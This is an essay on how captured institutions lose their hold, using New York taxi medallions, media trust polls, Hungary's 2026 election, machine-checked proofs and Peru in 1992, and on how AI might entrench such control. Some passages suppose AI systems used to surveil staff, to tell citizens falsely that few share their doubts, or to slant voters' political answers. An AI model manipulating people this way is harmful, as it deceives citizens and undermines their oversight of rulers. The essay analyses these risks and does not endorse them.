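Control usually weakens with time because rulers die, successors have different aims and officials reinterpret old orders. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could prevent this weakening. An institution could build its goals into an AI system, store exact copies in many places and compare them to find errors. If a new situation raised doubts about what the goals meant, the institution could run one of the stored copies and ask it.

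Suppose an institution has five copies of an AI, each with a 1% chance per year of its goals being corrupted, and repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority. The majority would be corrupted only if at least three copies failed in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the goals have a 99% chance of surviving for a thousand years. This assumes that the copies fail independently. If the original misunderstood its goals, all five copies would share the mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it.

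Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. It would need AI that reliably does what its builders intend, and enough power that no outsider could destroy it. They imagine, for example, that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up.

That second condition is very demanding. Perfect copying removes internal decay but doesn't stop rivals, rebellions or wars. If these threats have a 2% chance of ending control each year, control has only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. A group that controls one country's drug regulator or its main broadcasters is far too weak to rule out these threats. The argument therefore shows that permanent control may be technically possible, but it is much less useful for judging how likely anyone is to achieve it.

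Even a single government could make its control last by instructing the AI systems that run its offices to reject any change in who appoints judges or licenses certifiers. Its successors would have to find that instruction and remove it from every system before their own appointments could take effect. They could do so if they controlled the computers and had engineers who understood them, but a new government that depended on the old one's supplier might have neither.

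## How captured institutions lose their hold

Few groups have controlled an institution for as long as those arguments would allow. Some lost control because customers found a way around the institution or stopped believing it. Others lost an election or faced a rival with more money or more soldiers. In a few fields, people no longer need a certifier because they can now check claims themselves. AI could make most of these ways of losing control less likely, and some of them only transfer control to another small group.

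### Going round the licence

In 1937 New York made it illegal to run a taxi without a medallion, a metal plate bolted to the hood, and limited the number of medallions. Owners could resell them, and the city sold no new ones until 1996, so the price climbed for decades. Most of these prices come from the city's Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020). The latest is the taxi commissioner's estimate at a council hearing, from citymeetings.nyc's *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market* (2025).

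| Date | Price of one medallion |
| --- | --- |
| Late 1940s | $2,500 |
| 1985 | $100,000 |
| March 2014 | $1,164,378 |
| January 2018 | $188,796 |
| November 2019 | $164,518 |
| February 2025 | $90,000 to $200,000 |

The 2014 figure is an average for company-owned medallions, which cost more than those for owner-drivers. Later averages cover all types, but the price fell by more than 80% on either basis.

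Medallion owners kept their legal privilege throughout, which is that only yellow taxis may pick up street hails in most of Manhattan. Uber and its competitors, which arrived from about 2012, didn't need that right because their passengers booked by phone. The city treated their cars as "black cars", a category for pre-arranged rides that had mostly served business clients and had no limit on numbers. By early 2018 the apps were carrying 600,000 trips a day, while taxi trips had fallen from 485,000 a day to 296,000.

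New York's taxi medallion owners had paid full price for their privilege, which, on Tullock's argument, gave them a strong reason to defend it. In 2015 the mayor and council tried to cap the number of for-hire cars, but failed after Uber used its app to turn customers against the plan. By the time the city paused new licences in 2018, the number of cars had nearly doubled.

Uber explains only part of the crash in taxi medallion prices. An investigation reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times* (2020) found that reckless lending had pushed the price from $200,000 in 2002 to over $1 million in 2014, while drivers' incomes barely changed. The 2002 price is about $285,000 in 2019 money, and by late 2019 a medallion was worth a little over 40% less than that. Average daily fares per taxi fell by 52% between 2013 and 2019, according to New York City Council's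 *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force* (2020). By this rough estimate, bypass removed about half of the medallion's underlying value, and the rest of the fall was a bubble bursting.

Late buyers suffered most. Mohammed Hoque earned about $30,000 in 2014, the year he signed a loan contract requiring him to repay $1.7 million. More than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy by 2019. By the end of 2024, a city relief programme had arranged for lenders to forgive $473 million of debt, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024*.

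An AI certifier could lose most of its income in the same way while keeping its legal monopoly. A sole certifier might be able to charge $980 to sign off a service that costs $20 to produce. But if customers can get the service unsigned, and would pay at most $150 to avoid the extra risk and trouble, the certifier can charge no more than $150.

Anyone with a good enough computer can get around a captured institution by running an open-weight model at home. Companies can also move to a country with looser rules and sell from there. Both routes work best when nobody else has to accept the result. A will that someone drafts with a downloaded model is valid if they sign it properly before witnesses. A home reading of a CT scan is much less useful, because no surgeon will operate based on it and no insurer will pay.

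AI may also make captured institutions harder to bypass by making enforcement cheaper. The task force wanted more officers to catch drivers who picked up passengers illegally, because someone had to see each offence. An AI system could cheaply search advertisements and payments for unapproved services, and governments could require cloud companies to refuse to run unapproved models. If these measures raised the cost of bypassing the certifier from $150 to $600, the fee could rise to $600 too. Copies of unapproved models on home computers would still be hard to find, so businesses would probably lose the option of bypassing the certifier long before individuals did.

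### When people stop believing

A certifier's approval matters only while people trust it. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when patients support a drug regulator because it keeps them safe. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what the regulator does and how. Cognitive legitimacy exists when people take the regulator for granted and can hardly imagine life without it. A scandal can quickly destroy the first two, but a captured institution may still survive for years because people are used to it, especially if nobody has built an alternative.

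American news outlets have lost trust slowly. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from between 68% and 72% in the 1970s to 28% in 2025 (Gallup, *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*). It recovered to about a third in September 2026 (Saad 2026, *U.S. Media Trust*). The share was 50% among Democrats and 22% among Republicans (Fischer 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*).

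Another poll from the same month found much higher trust. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) found that 62% of Americans had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, 75% in local ones and 38% in social media. The national figure was 76% in 2016. Gallup sets a demanding standard by asking whether the media report "fully, accurately and fairly", while Pew counts people who have only "some" trust. Both polls show a long decline with a small recovery in 2026.

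People can distrust the news without wanting a weaker press. In August 2026, 80% of Americans, including 73% of Republicans, said that criticism from news organisations keeps political leaders from doing things they shouldn't (Pew Research Center's *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* (2026)). But general distrust is a clumsy remedy for media capture, because it also hurts the honest outlets that might expose the capture.

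Regulators have lost trust too. The health-policy organisation KFF found in January 2025 that 53% of Americans trusted the FDA's health recommendations at least a fair amount, down from 65% in mid-2023. That drop matters for the agency's advice, which people can ignore, but it didn't reduce the FDA's power over drug companies, which still need its approval to sell a new medicine.

Where speaking out is dangerous, belief can collapse much faster than these polls suggest. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly bigger. A few more people then speak up, which encourages others. The collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including their opponents.

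Suppose ten inspectors at a captured agency all think it is corrupt. One will complain publicly whatever the others do. A second will complain once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first complaint then sets off all the rest. If a second agency is the same except that its second inspector waits for two complaints instead of one, the first inspector complains and nobody follows. The two agencies are almost identical, and an outsider who surveyed the staff could not tell which was about to collapse.

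AI could help a ruler prevent such a collapse. A system that reads staff messages might identify the first inspector likely to complain before they do, and the ruler could use a chatbot to tell each citizen that hardly anyone shares their doubts. The same tools could also help dissidents find one another, if the dissidents control them or can at least use them privately. Rulers who punish dissent also have trouble learning what people think, because people hide their opinions from them as well as from one another.

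### Hungary's election

Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary since 2010, and his allies held most of its media. Mérték Media Monitor, a Hungarian research group, estimated in 2019 that public broadcasters and outlets close to his party, Fidesz, took nearly 80% of the news market's revenue. Their share of the audience was smaller. The television channel RTL and news sites such as Telex and 444 stayed independent, and Orbán did not control YouTube or Facebook.

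On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party by 37.8% of the vote to 53.6% (RFE/RL, *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*). Turnout was a record 79.5% in the preliminary count (PISM, *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*, 2026). Tisza won 138 of the 199 seats on the night and Fidesz won 55 (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, *Hungary election*, 2026), and Orbán conceded.

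Fidesz had written voting rules that favour the largest party, including one that gives extra seats to parties that win districts by wide margins. In 2026 these rules benefited Tisza. An analysis in Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) found that Tisza would have won two-thirds of the seats even without the extra seats.

Hungarians could see that the economy was doing badly without reading it in a newspaper. Central European Times' *Hungary's political earthquake* (2026) describes the economy Magyar inherited as stagnant. *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime*, by the Hungarian research institute Political Capital, adds that the government was trapped in its own information bubble. That fits Kuran's argument, because a leader surrounded by friendly media and frightened officials may be among the last to learn how unpopular he is.

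Small independent outlets also did the government great damage, as one had in Peru. In February 2024 the news site 444 reported that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who helped to cover up child abuse at a state children's home. She resigned eight days later. Magyar, until then a Fidesz insider, broke with the party and gave a long interview to the YouTube channel Partizán. The interview drew more than two million views in a country of under ten million people.

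But Hungary had independent outlets in 2022 too, and Fidesz won 135 seats that year. Media ownership changed little between that election and Orbán's defeat, while the economy got worse and voters gained a credible challenger. Orbán's control of the media may have protected him from ordinary discontent, but not from this much. One election can't show how much larger his defeat would have been with a free press.

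Tisza moved quickly on public media. On 23 June parliament voted by 145 to 39 to merge the main public media bodies into a new broadcasting company and make the state news agency, MTI, independent again. The old managers' terms ended on 27 June, according to ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026). *Мађарску чека највећа медијска реформа у савременој историји* (Јаковљевић, 2026) reported that MTI's journalists had demanded editorial independence immediately after the election. Some had presumably wanted it for years and kept quiet, as Kuran would expect, though others may just have been adjusting to new bosses.

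Digi24's *Sistemul instituțional al mass-media publice va fi în totalitate transformat în Ungaria* describes the nine-member council that will choose the new managers of Hungary's public media. The governing party and the opposition each nominate three members, and professional media organisations nominate the other three. Nobody who has held party office in the past five years can join. The politicians' nominees must leave when a new parliament forms, so a defeated party can't keep its people in place for years, as Law and Justice did in Poland.

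These safeguards did not all take effect immediately. The bill put the culture minister, Zoltán Tarr, in charge of public media until the new managers arrive (Avaz's *Nova vlast u Mađarskoj najavila promjene u javnim medijima*). Parliament will not set the first three-year budget until 2028, so until then the government has more opportunity to punish unwelcome coverage. Tisza's majority is also large enough to rewrite both the media law and the constitution.

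Private outlets are harder to change, because their owners kept their property when Orbán lost office. The Polish think tank OSW (2026) expected his camp to keep its influence in parts of the media and the economy, along with strong local organisations and loyal voters. Seizing those outlets would break the principle that also protects independent ones. But the new government can stop steering state advertising towards them, which would show how many can survive on their audiences alone.

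Orbán's campaign used AI-generated videos against Magyar, but Orbán still lost. A government could do much more if its allies owned the platforms and the chatbots that people ask about politics. A 16-point lead disappears if 8% of voters switch from the leader to the runner-up. A slanted assistant that most of the country used could shift that many votes without being extraordinarily persuasive.

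### Checks that need no certifier

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a kind of logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices in the puzzle. Each puzzle is a list of conditions that each involve three of these choices, and the task is to find out whether any set of choices satisfies them all.

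OpenAI's result would once have had to wait for expert referees to confirm it. But the proof came in a form that Lean, a freely available program, can check:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, including exact definitions of terms such as "running time".
2. The AI writes a proof in which every step follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier step.
3. A small core program inside Lean tests each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails.
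4. Anyone who doubts the result runs the same test on their own computer.

A reader can accept the proof without trusting OpenAI or understanding how its model found it, but they do have to trust Lean's core program and make sure that the formal theorem means what OpenAI says it means. Both the program and the theorem are far easier to inspect than a long proof. Journals have lost much of their power to decide which results are correct, though they can still decide which are important.

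Certifiers of safety and legality seldom face this threat, because their judgements depend on facts about the world and on words such as "reasonable".

| Claim | What a stranger needs to check it | Whom they still have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This proof is valid | The proof and a free program | Almost nobody |
| This open model scores 85 on a test | The model, the test and a powerful computer | Whoever wrote the test |
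| This pump's software never exceeds the maximum dose | The code and a formal proof | The pump's manufacturer and whoever chose the maximum |
| This drug is safe | A trial with thousands of patients | The people who ran the trial |
| This shutdown order was lawful | The evidence and a court's ruling | The judges |

A formal proof can establish that an insulin pump's software will never order more than ten units an hour, but not that ten units are safe for a particular patient, which takes medical evidence, or how small a risk is acceptable, which is a question of values.

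AI will probably make it much easier to prove things about software, so more products could be checked this way. These checks help only if outsiders can get what they need to run them. For example, if a developer keeps its model secret, no one else can repeat its safety tests.

### More money or more soldiers

A certifier can also lose its power when someone ignores it. On 5 April 1992 President Fujimori, with the army behind him, closed Peru's Congress and began dismissing judges, including most of the Supreme Court. In polls, roughly 80% of Peruvians approved, partly because they thought the courts were corrupt. Fujimori's circle took control of the courts, and his adviser Vladimiro Montesinos was soon bribing judges to keep it.

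Money can have a similar effect when a government hesitates to enforce its rules. Uber started carrying passengers in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without the city's permission. The city sued, and Uber withdrew for a few months, but by April 2015 Portland had written temporary rules that let it operate. In New York, as the Taxi Medallion Task Force pointed out, investors paid for the apps' losses while the apps competed for passengers. Taxi owners with loans to repay couldn't sustain such losses.

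The owners of the largest AI systems may be able to avoid a certifier without defying it, because most American plans for frontier AI focus on releasing models to customers. A developer could keep its best model to itself and use it to design drugs, trade shares or build the next model. It would need a regulator's approval to sell the drugs, but approval of the AI itself would matter much less. Overseeing this would require rules about how developers use models internally, and officials with enough access to check whether developers follow them.

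A government can still stop a wealthy company by sending police to a data centre or cutting off its electricity, although police and soldiers may refuse an order. AI makes it harder to end the capture of an institution in other ways, but it could make it easier for a government to do so by force, because a ruler with obedient machines would have less need for anyone's consent, including a court's. A captured regulator might then suddenly lose its power without the public gaining any.

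### Who held control afterwards

| Case | Who lost control | Who gained it | Did power spread? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York taxis | Medallion owners | Uber and Lyft | Mostly no |
| Trust in American news | Established outlets | Audiences, and the platforms that choose what they see | Partly |
| Hungary | Orbán's party and its appointees | Tisza, and the new media council if it stays independent | Partly, so far |
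| Machine-checked proofs | Journals and referees | Anyone with a computer | Yes, for checking |
| Peru in 1992 | Congress and the courts | Fujimori and the army | No |

New York's passengers gained more rides and a choice of services, but control of the trade became more concentrated. The city's 13,587 taxi medallions belong to many owners. Uber and Lyft handled 22.1 million of the 24.0 million for-hire trips in December 2025, not counting yellow taxis, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). Uber also sends bookings to yellow taxis, including more than 800,000 requests in Manhattan in one recent month. That is almost a quarter of the number of trips taxis completed in an average month of 2024.

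Drivers gained little from the change. Yellow-cab drivers now take home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax, and the city's 87,000 Uber and Lyft drivers earn about as much (Khalifeh, 2026, *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*). The city has also gone back to limiting the number of cars. By February 2026 the only new for-hire licences available were for wheelchair-accessible cars, so a new app would have to rely mostly on cars that Uber and Lyft already use.

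Machine-checked proof spread power furthest because nobody can withdraw the checker from people who already have a copy. The same is true of an open-weight model, although whoever trains the next version decides whether to release it. Uber, by contrast, can change its terms or remove a driver from its app at any time. Even in mathematics, only checking has spread so far, because finding a proof like OpenAI's still takes a model and computing power that very few companies have.

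Tisza could still either free Hungary's institutions or capture them itself. It holds more power in parliament than Fidesz did, and it has used some of that power to give the opposition seats on the body that oversees public media. Hungarians can vote Tisza out in 2030 if the election is fair, which New Yorkers cannot do to Uber's management.
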